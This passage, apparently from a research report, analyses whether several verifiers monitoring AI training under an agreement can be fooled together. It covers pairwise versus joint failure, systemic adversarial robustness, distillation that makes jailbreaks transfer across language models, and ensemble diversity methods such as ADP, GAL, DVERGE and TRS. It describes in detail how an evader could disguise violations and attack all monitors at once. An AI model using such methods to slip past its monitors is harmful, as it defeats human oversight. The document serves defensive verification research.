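All these comparisons of language models used questions that nobody had altered to make a model fail, so agreement on wrong answers does not by itself prove that an attack on one model would work on another.

Shared errors on ordinary inputs and adversarial transfer can each occur without the other. Liu and colleagues' adversarial examples transferred between image networks that had all classified the original photographs correctly. Conversely, two language models might struggle with the same difficult code, while a misleading comment written to fool one of them has no effect on the other.

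The multiple-choice figures also don't translate directly into the failure rate of a verifier that only passes or flags a record. When two such verifiers both miss a violation, they have both passed it, so they always agree on the wrong answer. The relevant figure is how often they miss the same violation. Goel and colleagues' measure can be used for this because, with two possible verdicts and no stated probabilities, it shows only whether the models' errors fall on the same items more often than their accuracies predict.

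Ordinary errors still matter to an evader. If several models already overlook one kind of violation, the evader can commit that kind without constructing an adversarial example. Building the models in different places may not help, because they will all read the same records. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a panel of three models, from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta, chosen because their makers had trained them as independently as possible. Their errors were still not independent when all three read the same retrieved text. In an inspection, that shared text may be a log the evader wrote.

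## From transfer between pairs to failure of a whole group

Most of the experiments so far compare models two at a time. For an agreement that relies on three or more verifiers, the relevant figure is the share of violations for which a single disguise gets past every verifier. Even exact transfer rates between pairs don't determine that share.

### Two groups with the same transfer rates

Suppose verifiers A, B and C all catch a violation when it is undisguised. The evader has four disguised versions of it, numbered 1 to 4. The table compares two hypothetical groups of verifiers, a "ring" in which each pair shares a different weakness and a "hub" in which all three share the same one.

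| | Ring | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that fool A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Versions that fool B | 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Versions that fool C | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Transfer rate between every pair | 50% | 50% |
| Versions that fool all three | None | 1 |
| Versions that pass under the any-alarm rule | None | 1 |
| Versions that pass under majority vote | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

In both groups, two versions fool A and one of those two also fools B, so the transfer rate from A to B is 50%. The other pairs have the same rate in both directions. Yet the any-alarm rule stops every version in the ring but lets version 1 through in the hub. Majority vote fails in both groups but does worse in the ring, where three of the four versions fool two verifiers.

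Even if every pair of verifiers were independent, the pairwise rates would not determine how often all three fail together. If the evader picks a version at random, each verifier misses it with probability 1/2, and both verifiers in any pair miss it with probability 1/4, as independence predicts. If all three were independent, they would all miss it with probability 1/8, but the actual probability is 0 in the ring and 1/4 in the hub.

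Some proposals for measuring independence still consider only pairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses AI systems that write software and other AI systems that check it. It defines independence as a property of a pair and measures it by dividing the rate at which flaws get past both the builder and the checker by the rate expected if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence. This is enough for one builder and one checker, because they are the whole group. But inspectors who calculated this ratio for each pair of verifiers in the ring and the hub would get 1 every time and might approve both groups.

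Measures designed for whole groups can also fail to distinguish the ring from the hub. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten measures, four of which average over pairs and six of which do not. It shows that one of the six is just the average disagreement between pairs multiplied by a constant. For the four disguised versions here, nine of the ten measures give the ring and the hub identical scores.

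The tenth, coincident failure diversity, favours the wrong group. For *L* classifiers, with *p*ᵢ as the share of inputs that fool exactly *i* of them, it is

CFD = [1 / (1 − *p*₀)] × Σ *p*ᵢ (*L* − *i*) / (*L* − 1)

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *L*. A higher score means more diversity. The ring scores 0.5 and the hub 0.75, because the measure rewards inputs that fool only one classifier and the hub has three of those. An agreement that used the any-alarm rule and chose the higher score would choose the group that a single disguise can defeat.

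Kuncheva and Whitaker studied ordinary errors and majority voting, so they did not design their measures to find the worst input. Even for ordinary errors and majority voting, their results made them doubt that diversity measures help much in building groups of classifiers.

### What pairwise rates can establish

Pairwise rates do set limits on joint failure. Suppose an evader makes a set of disguises that all fool A, and a share *t* of them fools each of the other verifiers. The share that fools the whole group can't exceed *t*. Each of the other verifiers catches a share 1 − *t*, and even if no two of them catch the same disguises, a group of *n* verifiers catches at most (*n* − 1)(1 − *t*). The share that fools everyone is therefore at least

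1 − (*n* − 1)(1 − *t*)

or zero, if that is negative.

| Transfer rate from A to each other verifier | Share that fools all of three | Share that fools all of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0–20% | 0–20% |
| 50% | 0–50% | 0–50% |
| 80% | 60–80% | 20–80% |
| 95% | 90–95% | 80–95% |

A high transfer rate guarantees that many disguises fool the whole group. If the rate is low, few disguises made to fool A in that particular way will fool the whole group, but the evader might make better ones by starting from B.

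*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) warns that an attacker facing a group of image classifiers can start from the member whose adversarial examples transfer best. Suppose disguises made against A fool B and C 90% of the time each, while disguises made against B or C fool each of the other two verifiers only 10% of the time. The six transfer rates average 37%, but by the formula above, at least 80% of the disguises made against A fool all three verifiers.

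An evader with several surrogates can also attack them all at once. Liu and colleagues did this with four image networks, then tested the altered images on a fifth. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, reproduces the full results. The four attacked networks classified none of the altered images correctly, so the 94% to 100% of images that fooled the fifth network fooled all five, which directly measures joint failure.

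Low transfer is even less reassuring if the group averages its members' outputs. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates adversarial examples that fool both members of a pair from those that fool only one. It concludes that reducing transfer between members is not enough to make the group robust, because examples that fool only one member can also fool the group.

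### Counting the inputs needed to fool a group

A newer measure drops pairs altogether. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, ask how many different inputs an attacker needs to fool a chosen share of a group, counting a model as fooled if at least one of the inputs fools it. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest such number divided by the size of the group:

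SAR = *k* / *M*

where *M* is the number of models and *k* is the smallest number of permitted inputs that between them fool the chosen share. If no set of inputs can do so, the score is 1. A low score means that a few inputs are enough because the models share weaknesses.

The evader needs two versions to fool all three verifiers in the ring. Version 1 fools A and C, and version 2 fools B, so the score is 2/3. In the hub, version 1 is enough, so the score is 1/3. The measure therefore separates two groups that pairwise rates don't distinguish. If the chosen share is two thirds of the group, one version is enough for either group, and both score 1/3.

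With real models nobody has a complete list of the inputs that fool each one, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the score with a greedy procedure:

1. Search for one input that fools as many of the models as possible.
2. Set aside the models it fools.
3. Search for another input that fools as many of the remaining models as possible, and repeat until the chosen share has failed.

If a joint search fools none of the remaining models, the procedure attacks one of them alone and drops it if that fails too.

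The result is an upper bound on the true score. Any set of inputs the procedure finds fools the chosen share, so the smallest possible set can't be larger. It may be smaller, because the search may have missed a better input or the procedure may not have picked the smallest set from the inputs it found.

The second problem can arise even with a perfect search. Suppose one input fools models 1, 2 and 3, another fools 4, 5 and 6, and a third fools 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy procedure first takes the input that fools four models, then needs both of the others to fool models 1 and 6. Its score is 3/6, although the first two inputs fool all six models and the true score is therefore 2/6.

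Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error. If each search finds an input that fools at least a fraction α of the most models any input could fool, then

estimated *k* ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × true *k*

where τ is the number of models the attacker has to fool. For eight models and a perfect search, the estimate is at most about 3.1 times too high. If the search finds inputs only half as good as the best, the limit rises to about 5.2. But nobody can observe α, and no efficient attack can guarantee a value for it in general (unless a famously hard class of computing problems turns out to be easy). A high score may therefore mean that the models have different weaknesses, or that the attack missed a common one.

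### What happens when models share a teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three groups of 20 classifiers trained on the MNIST handwritten digits.

| Group | What differed between the 20 models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Random starting values only | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Also the training samples and how the researchers altered the images for training | 98.3% |
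| High diversity | Also the architecture: 16 convolutional networks of several designs and 4 simpler networks | 99.2% |

When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the high-diversity group scored substantially higher than the other two, and it still scored higher when the researchers allowed larger changes. This fits the earlier finding that attacks transfer better between models with the same architecture. However, convolutional networks may be harder to fool individually, which would raise the group's score even if its members' weaknesses overlapped as much as those in the other groups.

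A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers trained a separate "teacher" network, had it label 240,000 images of digits, and trained the 20 high-diversity models further on those labels. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the group then fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed. The models' weaknesses had become more alike, and testing each model alone would not have revealed this.

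Developers also commonly train one language model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. The researchers took a group of eight models from five companies and a group of six (five Qwen models and one Llama model). They trained each group on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. A model counted as fooled if a separate classifier judged its answer harmful. The table gives the average number of inputs the greedy procedure needed for each of 100 harmful requests.

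| | Original models | After the first teacher | After the second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fool all eight | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| To fool four of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| To fool all six | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| To fool three of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Both groups became easier to fool together. Most of the fall in the average number of inputs needed came after the first teacher for the group of eight and after the second for the group of six. By the end, fooling half of the group of six took close to one input on average, which is the minimum.

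Two features of the scoring complicate these averages. A model that answers the original harmful request counts as fooled without any attack, so training that only made the models refuse less often would lower the score. When the attack never fooled the whole group, the researchers gave the maximum score of 1, so a single model that resists the attack can keep a group's score high even if all the others share a weakness. The figures for fooling half the group are less sensitive to one such model, and for the group of eight they fell by a similar proportion.

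The researchers also measured individual robustness in a third group, of ten small language models. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced individual robustness by 5.3% and the systemic score at 85% coverage by 15.0%. This suggests that the systemic decline reflects more than each model becoming less robust individually. A comparison group with a different teacher for each model would show how much of the decline comes from sharing one.

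The practical worry for an agreement is that two companies might design their verifiers separately but use the same large model to label training examples, because labelling by hand is slow. If the digit experiment is a guide, their verifiers could then share weaknesses that nobody would find by attacking each one separately.

### One workload and many verifiers

Systemic adversarial robustness is a suitable measure when an attacker can use several inputs and add up the successes. For example, someone trying to misuse a collection of chatbots can send a different message to each. An evader with one workload usually can't do this, because every verifier examines the same workload. In the ring, version 1 fools A and C, but B raises the alarm. Version 2 would have fooled B, but the inspectors already have evidence from version 1.

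Under the any-alarm rule, then, a single workload gets caught whether fooling the whole group takes two inputs or eight. Averaging the scores over many violations can rank a less secure group above a more secure one. Suppose that fooling all eight verifiers in one group takes one disguise for each of 30 violations and eight disguises for each of another 70. The average is 5.9 disguises per violation, for a score of 0.74. A second group of eight always takes exactly two disguises to fool, so it scores 0.25. The first group scores higher, even though an evader can get 30 violations past it and none past the second.

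The measure still contains the information an agreement needs if inspectors look at each violation separately and vary the share of the group to be fooled. The largest share that one input can fool is the most the evader can achieve with a single workload. That share is two thirds in the ring, which defeats a majority vote but not the any-alarm rule, and the whole group in the hub. Inspectors could then report the percentage of violations for which one input fools every verifier, which is the joint failure rate under attack.

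In some inspections, an evader's successes against individual verifiers would add up. For instance, if each verifier asks for its own sample of training records, the evader might prepare a different sample for each. A low systemic score would then mean the evader needs to develop only a few kinds of disguise. Giving every verifier the same records, or letting verifiers compare what they received, would make it harder to tailor the samples.

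### Why high transfer proves more than low transfer

An input that fools two verifiers is direct evidence that they share a weakness. The testers need only confirm that both verifiers caught the original violation and that the altered version is still a violation. They don't need to show that the attack was strong enough, because it succeeded.

Low transfer shows only that the attacks the testers tried, from the sources they had, rarely succeeded. A different attack or source may do far better. For the deepfake detectors, the transfer rate averaged 7.21% but reached 64.48% when only the best of many attempts counted. Mamede and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples from different sources expose different weaknesses in a target, so testing each source separately and averaging the results hides most of them.

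Even the 64.48% figure covers one target detector at a time, and a different version of a fake may fool each detector. The figure therefore does not directly measure how often one picture fools many detectors. Mamede and colleagues have released all 240,000 altered pictures, the detector configurations and the evaluation code, so others could count how many detectors each picture fools.

Testers who want a low result to be stronger evidence should attack the whole group at once, as a capable evader would, and show that the attack can succeed. Mamede and colleagues checked that their attacks nearly always fooled the detector they were made against, but this only validates attacks on a single model. Testers could validate a joint attack by trying it on a group of near-identical models, which ought to fail together. If the attack can't find a common weakness there, its failure against a diverse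 group is little evidence that the diverse group lacks one.

Instead of trying attacks, Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, certified groups of image classifiers by proving that no permitted change to an image could fool all of them. The simplest method is to certify one member, because if no permitted change can fool that model, none can fool the whole group. This method misses cases in which every model can be fooled but no single change fools any two of them.

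Their other method treats the group as a single network that averages its members' outputs. If a change made every member score the same wrong answer highest, that answer would also have the highest average score. So a proof that no change can make the averaged network answer wrongly also proves that no change can make all the members give the same wrong answer.

Jonas and Evans tested this on handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They certified 72.7% of test images for a single network and 85.4% for a group of ten that rejects any image on which its members disagree. At most 14.6% of the images could therefore be changed within that limit to fool the whole group, whatever the attack. The true figure may be lower, because failing to find a proof does not mean that an attack exists. However, the ten networks also disagreed about 9.7% of ordinary images, which would be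 false alarms under the any-alarm rule. Certifying models one by one was almost useless for proving that no change could fool a majority of a group of five.

The networks were tiny by modern standards, and Jonas and Evans say that their methods can't yet handle larger ones. A certificate also covers only a specified set of changes. For images of digits, that set is defined by a limit on how much each pixel can change. A comparable guarantee for workloads would need a precise description of every change an evader could make to a training run and still get a useful model.

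## Training models to fail differently

Verifiers with different architectures, pretraining and data can still learn the same weaknesses. A developer can also train several models together and penalise shared weaknesses by adding a term to the training loss that rises when the models become too alike.

Researchers developed four well-known versions of this idea between 2019 and 2021 and tested them on ensembles that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. These ensembles usually average the outputs of their member models.

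### Different wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members to agree on the right label but differ in the wrong labels they find plausible. Their method is adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. It takes the probabilities that each member gives to the wrong labels, scales that list of numbers to length 1, and makes the lists the columns of a matrix *M*. The diversity of the ensemble on that input is

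*D* = det(*M*ᵀ*M*)

For two members, *D* is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. *D* is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if the members have no wrong labels in common. Suppose one member gives a photograph of a dog a 70% probability of being a dog and 10% each of being a car, a frog or a ship. If a second member also gives "dog" 70% but divides the other 30% between plane, truck and cat, *D* is 1. A change to the photograph that pushes the first member towards "frog" should then be less likely to push the second towards it too.

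The members train together to minimise

sum of the members' ordinary losses − α*H* − β log *D*

where α and β set the strength of the two extra terms. *H* is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the average spreads its probability over many labels. Pang and colleagues prove that log *D* achieves nothing without the entropy term. The ordinary loss would push every member towards complete certainty in the right label, leaving no probability to spread.

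An ADP ensemble of three small networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs classified 48.4% of photographs correctly when an attacker with full access to the networks changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary ensemble classified 23.4% correctly. On unaltered photographs, the ADP ensemble had a slightly lower error rate than the ordinary one (6.56% compared with 6.78%), although its individual members made more errors than the ordinary ensemble's members.

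ADP does not suit a verifier that only passes or flags a workload. A violation then has only one possible wrong verdict, so each list has a single entry, which scales to 1. The lists are therefore identical, and *D* is always 0. More detailed labels would not solve the problem. If three verifiers mistake a hidden training run for serving users, mining cryptocurrency and rendering video respectively, their wrong answers are as diverse as possible by ADP's measure, but all three still pass the run.

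### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised the members for having aligned gradients, since a small attack on one model transfers to another to the extent that their gradients point the same way. Their gradient alignment loss is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos φ_ab)

where the sum covers every pair of members *a* and *b*, and φ_ab is the angle between their gradients on the same input. It acts as a smooth substitute for the largest cosine among the pairs, which would be slow to minimise directly. The full training loss is the average of the members' ordinary losses plus λ · GAL. A larger λ makes the members differ more but costs accuracy.

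GAL could apply to verifiers with two verdicts, because it depends on what changes a verdict, not on which wrong label results. But it needs models with useful gradients, which rules out random forests. Even with neural networks, Kariyappa and Qureshi had to replace the common ReLU unit because it set so many gradient entries to zero that training stalled.

Training with Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) is claimed to protect an ensemble only against attackers who lack access to it and must use a surrogate. In one test, the target and the surrogate were each ensembles of five networks, trained separately but with the same architecture and the same CIFAR-10 training data. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.03, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. The most successful attack on the GAL ensemble reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while the same attack reduced an ordinary ensemble's accuracy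 to 10.2%. On unaltered photographs, the GAL ensemble was 84.0% accurate and the ordinary ensemble was 88.9% accurate.

### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

Non-robust features, the useful but easily reversed patterns that Ilyas and colleagues identified, are the starting point for Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*. Their method produces pictures that exploit one member's non-robust features, then trains the other members to resist them:

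1. Take two training photographs, such as a cat and a ship.
2. Alter the ship slightly until one layer inside member A responds to it almost as it responds to the cat. A person still sees a ship, but A tends to see a cat.
3. Train member B to label the altered picture "ship".
4. Do the same for every other pair of members, in both directions.

The loss for member *i* is

Σ *L*ᵢ(*x*′ⱼ, *y*ₛ)

where the sum covers every other member *j*, *x*′ⱼ is a picture altered to mislead *j*, and *y*ₛ is the label for what the picture looks like. The original formula also had a term for accuracy on unaltered photographs, as *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) sets out. Yang and colleagues dropped that term because the altered pictures are close enough to ordinary ones to teach the same thing.

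Adversarial training makes a model stop using non-robust features, while DVERGE lets B keep using those that don't mislead A. DVERGE should therefore reduce accuracy less, but each member still has its own weaknesses.

Yang and colleagues measured transfer between members on 1,000 photographs that all the members classified correctly, allowing changes of up to 0.03. In a DVERGE ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. In an ADP ensemble, the figure was 60% to 70%. In a GAL ensemble, two of the three members shared more than 80% of such examples, even though the method penalises alignment.

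DVERGE did not always make every pair of members fail differently. When Yang and colleagues trained five members with larger alterations than in their main experiments, 79% of the examples made against the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% transferred in the other direction. This ensemble was more accurate than the main five-member version against attacks made on outside surrogates (66.5% compared with 57.2%), but less accurate against smaller attacks made directly on each ensemble (42.3% compared with 48.9%). Yang and colleagues suspect that the overlap between some members explains the lower accuracy under direct attack. If so, testing only with outside surrogates would have favoured the ensemble whose members shared a weakness.

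### Why different gradients are not enough

Unrelated gradients may give little protection against an evader who attacks all the verifiers at once. Suppose *n* verifiers have gradients of equal length, all at right angles to one another. A small change along one verifier's gradient does not affect the others, so the transfer rate between any two is close to zero. But an evader with a surrogate for each verifier can move along the sum of all *n* gradients. Each verifier's loss then rises by 1/√*n* as much as it would under a direct attack of the same size on that verifier alone. Fooling all of them therefore takes a change about √*n* times as long as fooling one, which is 1.7 times as long for three verifiers and 3.2 times for ten.

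Opposed gradients would protect better, because any small change that raised one verifier's loss would lower the other's. Only two verifiers can have fully opposed gradients. Among *n* verifiers, the pairwise cosines can't all be below −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.5 for three. At that limit the *n* gradient directions sum to zero, so no small change raises every loss at once. *TRS* (2021), which introduces the fourth method, warns that models with opposite gradients contradict each other on the same input, and it aims for right angles instead. Under an any-alarm rule, such contradictions would help if both verifiers could stay accurate.

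Gradients also describe a model's behavior only very close to an input. Two models may have gradients at right angles on the original photograph but similar gradients a short distance away, where a multi-step attack will find them. *TRS* therefore considers smoothness as well. A model is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the input changes, and β is the maximum rate of that change over all inputs.

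The paper proves two limits on transfer between two smooth models. The first is a floor. If both models are accurate, an attack usually fools the source, and the two gradients are similar on every input, then the attack must also fool the target at least a certain share of the time. The second is a ceiling. If both models have low ordinary losses and small gradients, and the gradients are never closely aligned, then only a limited share of attacks can fool both. For attacks of length at most ε that aim for a chosen wrong label, the ceiling is

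(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − βε²]

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and ℓ is either model's smallest loss for the wrong label on any unaltered input. *B* is the greatest length of either model's gradient, and *S* is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive. When the gradients are at right angles, the square root is 1/√2, the share of a direct attack's effect that an evader keeps when attacking two such models at once.

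The table applies the formula to invented values, with ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1 and ℓ = 3.

| Models | *S* | ε*B* | βε² | Highest possible transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with identical gradients | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Smooth, with gradients at right angles | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Less smooth, with gradients at right angles | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 34% |
| Smooth, with identical gradients half as long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.6% |

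In this example, making the gradients perpendicular lowers the ceiling by about a quarter, while halving their length lowers it by more than half. If the models are rough enough, there is no ceiling, however different their gradients are. The theorem gives sufficient conditions for low transfer, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) summarises it as showing that both conditions are required, which the theorem does not prove.

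For each pair of members, the *TRS* method adds this penalty to the training loss:

λ₁ |cos φ| + λ₂ max (‖∇*L*₁‖ + ‖∇*L*₂‖)

The first term pushes the gradients towards right angles with each other. For the second, the method searches near each training input for the point where the gradients are longest, then shrinks them there. This training does not guarantee the theorem's conditions, which must hold for every possible input.

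The second term made a large difference on CIFAR-10. Under a 50-step attack with changes of up to 0.01, an ensemble trained with only the cosine term was 0.0% accurate. Shrinking the gradients only at the training images raised accuracy to 15.7%, and shrinking them across the surrounding area raised it to 50.5%.

Only part of that gain comes from making the members different. Smaller gradients also make each member harder to fool by itself, and would do so even in an ensemble of identical models. *TRS* reports that both terms are important but that the smoothness term contributed slightly more.

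### What later tests found

The table compares the accuracy that each method's developers reported under attack with later measurements by other researchers. The attackers had full access to the ensemble in every row except GAL's, where they used surrogates.

| Method | Data and largest change per pixel | First reported | Measured later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | MNIST, 0.1 | 82.8% | 4.5% (*TRS*) |
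| ADP | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 9.3% (Yang and colleagues); 9.0% (*TRS*) |
| ADP | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 30.4% | 0.4% (Yang and colleagues); 0.1% (*TRS*) |
| GAL | CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 50.0% | 33.3%, or 9.2% with surrogates also trained with GAL (Yang and colleagues) |
| DVERGE | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 37.4% | 37.1% (*TRS*) |
| DVERGE | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 10.2% | 10.5% (*TRS*) |

ADP's protection almost vanished. Poor reproduction of the method is unlikely to explain this, because the two sets of results nearly agree under the one-step fast gradient sign method. With changes of up to 0.02, Pang and colleagues reported 61.7% and *TRS* reported 58.8%.

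The main difference is the strength of the many-step attack. Pang and colleagues used ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Yang and colleagues used 50 steps, each a fifth of the permitted change, and tried five random starting points. Pang and colleagues' attack was weak even against ordinary ensembles. One was still 23.4% accurate under it, while a similar one was only 1.1% accurate under the stronger attack.

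ADP was also among the 13 published defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. The developers of these defences had generally tried such attacks, but their attempts were incomplete.

The figures for GAL are lower for two reasons. Yang and colleagues counted a photograph as correct only if the ensemble resisted all 30 altered versions of it, a stricter test than the original. They also gave the attacker surrogates trained with the same method, which lowered accuracy from 33.3% to 9.2%. The GAL ensemble was 0.5% accurate against an attacker with full access, although Kariyappa and Qureshi had not claimed it would resist one.

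*TRS* reproduced DVERGE's results almost exactly, but it used much the same kind of attack, so the agreement does not rule out that a better attack would succeed more often. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that the best attacks then available made ensembles of this type look considerably more robust than they were. It attributes this partly to the ensembles being especially difficult for gradient-based methods to attack. Its own attack changes the weight given to each member. These findings are a reason to treat even the reproduced figures for DVERGE, and the 50.5% for *TRS*, as upper limits.

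### How a badly aimed attack makes models look different

The ensemble trained only to have different gradients shows how easily an attack can miss a weakness. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 0.02, it was 56.1% accurate, compared with 44.2% for the full *TRS* ensemble. Under a 50-step attack it was 0.0% accurate, even with changes half as large. Training had changed the gradients at the original photographs, which the one-step attack uses to choose its direction, but an attack that recalculates its direction as it moves could still easily find errors nearby.

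Testers can sometimes detect obfuscated gradients, which mislead an attack without removing the model's weakness, by comparing attacks. An attacker with full access to an ensemble should do at least as well as one with only a surrogate. But an eight-member ADP ensemble was 4.9% accurate under the direct attack and 0.4% accurate under attacks made with surrogates, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of obfuscated gradients.

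An attack can also aim at the wrong goal. Suppose three verifiers each give the probability that a workload is a violation and raise an alarm above 0.5. An evader is choosing between two disguises:

| Disguise | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C | Average | Any-alarm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.33 | C raises an alarm |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | No alarm |

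An attack that minimises the average score selects the first disguise, even though lowering A's and B's scores further is useless once both are fooled. The testers would see C catch it and might conclude that C does not share the others' weakness. An attack that minimises the highest of the three scores would find the second disguise, which fools all three. Testing a group under the any-alarm rule therefore requires an attack that targets whichever verifier is still hardest to fool.

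If a verifier were chosen at random for each inspection, an evader would need another kind of attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* examines ensembles that pick one member at random to judge each input. It concludes that their apparent gains in robustness gave a "false sense of security" and offers a new attack suited to them. An evader facing a random choice does best with the disguise that fools the most verifiers, regardless of its effect on their average score.

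### Resisting attack and failing separately

How well an ensemble resists attack is a separate question from whether its members fail on different inputs. An ensemble of identical, very robust models would resist most attacks, but any attack that fooled one member would fool them all. If the members were weak in different ways, attacks would rarely transfer between them, but an attack designed against all of them at once might still succeed easily.

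Yang and colleagues' measurements include cases close to both extremes. The table gives the accuracy of three-network ensembles on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03.

| Training method | Unaltered photographs | Attack through surrogates | Attack with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
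| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 44.1% |

An attack on one DVERGE member fooled another only 3% to 6% of the time, but an attack on the whole ensemble reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. The low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the ensemble withstands an attacker with access to every member. This agrees with the earlier finding that reducing transfer between members does not make an ensemble robust.

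Yang and colleagues compared different layers for DVERGE's second step. Using the last block of layers instead of the first reduced transfer between members, as the method intends, but the resulting ensemble was only 32.8% accurate against attacks through surrogates, compared with 50.7% when they used the first block. Using early layers had made each member more robust by itself, and this mattered more than the difference in transfer.

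The 2.2% is also not a joint failure rate, because these ensembles average their members' outputs, and the average can be wrong when only one or two members are. DVERGE might protect better under an any-alarm rule than the table's figures indicate, but measuring how much better would require an attack aimed at fooling every member.

Adversarial training resisted full-access attacks far better than any of the diversity methods alone, but it lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered photographs, which would be a serious drawback for a verifier. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training in a three-member ensemble recovered about 4 of those points and slightly improved resistance to attacks built on surrogate models, but weakened resistance to full-access attacks. Yang and colleagues think that a network has limited capacity, so learning more robust features leaves less room for diverse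 non-robust ones.

Adding members helped DVERGE much more than it helped the adversarially trained ensemble. Going from three networks to eight raised the adversarially trained ensemble's accuracy under full-access attack from 48.2% to 48.9%, while DVERGE's rose from 2.2% to 10.7%. DVERGE's accuracy against attacks built on surrogates rose from 51.0% to 65.0%. An agreement that relied on individually robust verifiers might therefore gain little from adding more of them, while one that relied on diverse verifiers would gain more from each but start from a much weaker position.

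### Joint training between rivals

All four methods need the members to learn from one another during training. A single research team can arrange this easily because it owns every model. Two rival states would have to give each other information that would help each evade the other's verifier.

| Method | What each party would have to reveal during training | How an evader could use it |
|---|---|---|
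| ADP | Its model's probabilities for the shared training examples | To train a surrogate that imitates the model |
| GAL and *TRS* | Its model's gradients on those examples | To learn how to alter an input to fool the model |
| DVERGE | Training examples altered to mislead its model | As ready-made adversarial examples, or as a guide to making more |

The parties could keep their models' weights secret in each case, but this would protect them less. Papernot and colleagues built an effective surrogate for Amazon's model from 800 labelled queries, and a joint training run would involve far more exchanges. The parties would also have to train on the same examples. Mamede and colleagues found that shared training data makes attacks more likely to transfer, so the diversity term would first have to undo that effect.

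A neutral organisation could train all the verifiers and hand one to each party. Neither party would see the other's model during training, but the parties would no longer have built their verifiers independently. One leak could expose every verifier, and a dishonest employee might plant the same backdoor in all of them. If one party later retrained its verifier alone, the new version might again share the others' weaknesses.

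Each party might instead use DVERGE within its own group of models. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this when they attacked DVERGE ensembles using separate ensembles trained in the same way. With changes of up to 0.03, accuracy was much lower than under attacks made with ordinary surrogates:

| Members in the target ensemble | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates trained with DVERGE |
|---|---|---|
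| 3 | 51.0% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 32.0% |

DVERGE trains the members of an ensemble to differ from one another, but not to differ from the members of another ensemble. One team trained both ensembles with the same architecture and data, so ensembles from rival states might have less in common. But an evader who knew that the other side used DVERGE could train a DVERGE ensemble as a surrogate.

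A fourth option requires no exchange between the parties. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trains a model on adversarial examples made against other, already trained models. Two ImageNet networks trained this way became more robust to examples transferred from models not used in the training. Each party could do the same with public models, without seeing its rival's verifier. But teaching a verifier to resist attacks made against public models doesn't necessarily make it fail separately from other verifiers. If both parties trained against the same public models, their verifiers might be left with the same remaining weaknesses.

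Instead of training jointly, the parties could test the finished verifiers for shared failures. A neutral laboratory could hold copies of the verifiers, attack them together, and tell the parties only whether they needed to replace one. This would reveal much less than joint training. But the test could only reject a pair that fails together, and the parties would still have to find a way to build a better pair.

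## Detectors that check workloads, weights and training claims

Most of the evidence on adversarial transfer comes from photographs, handwritten digits and malware. Verifiers under an agreement would instead examine chip readings, model weights and training logs.

### Disguised training runs

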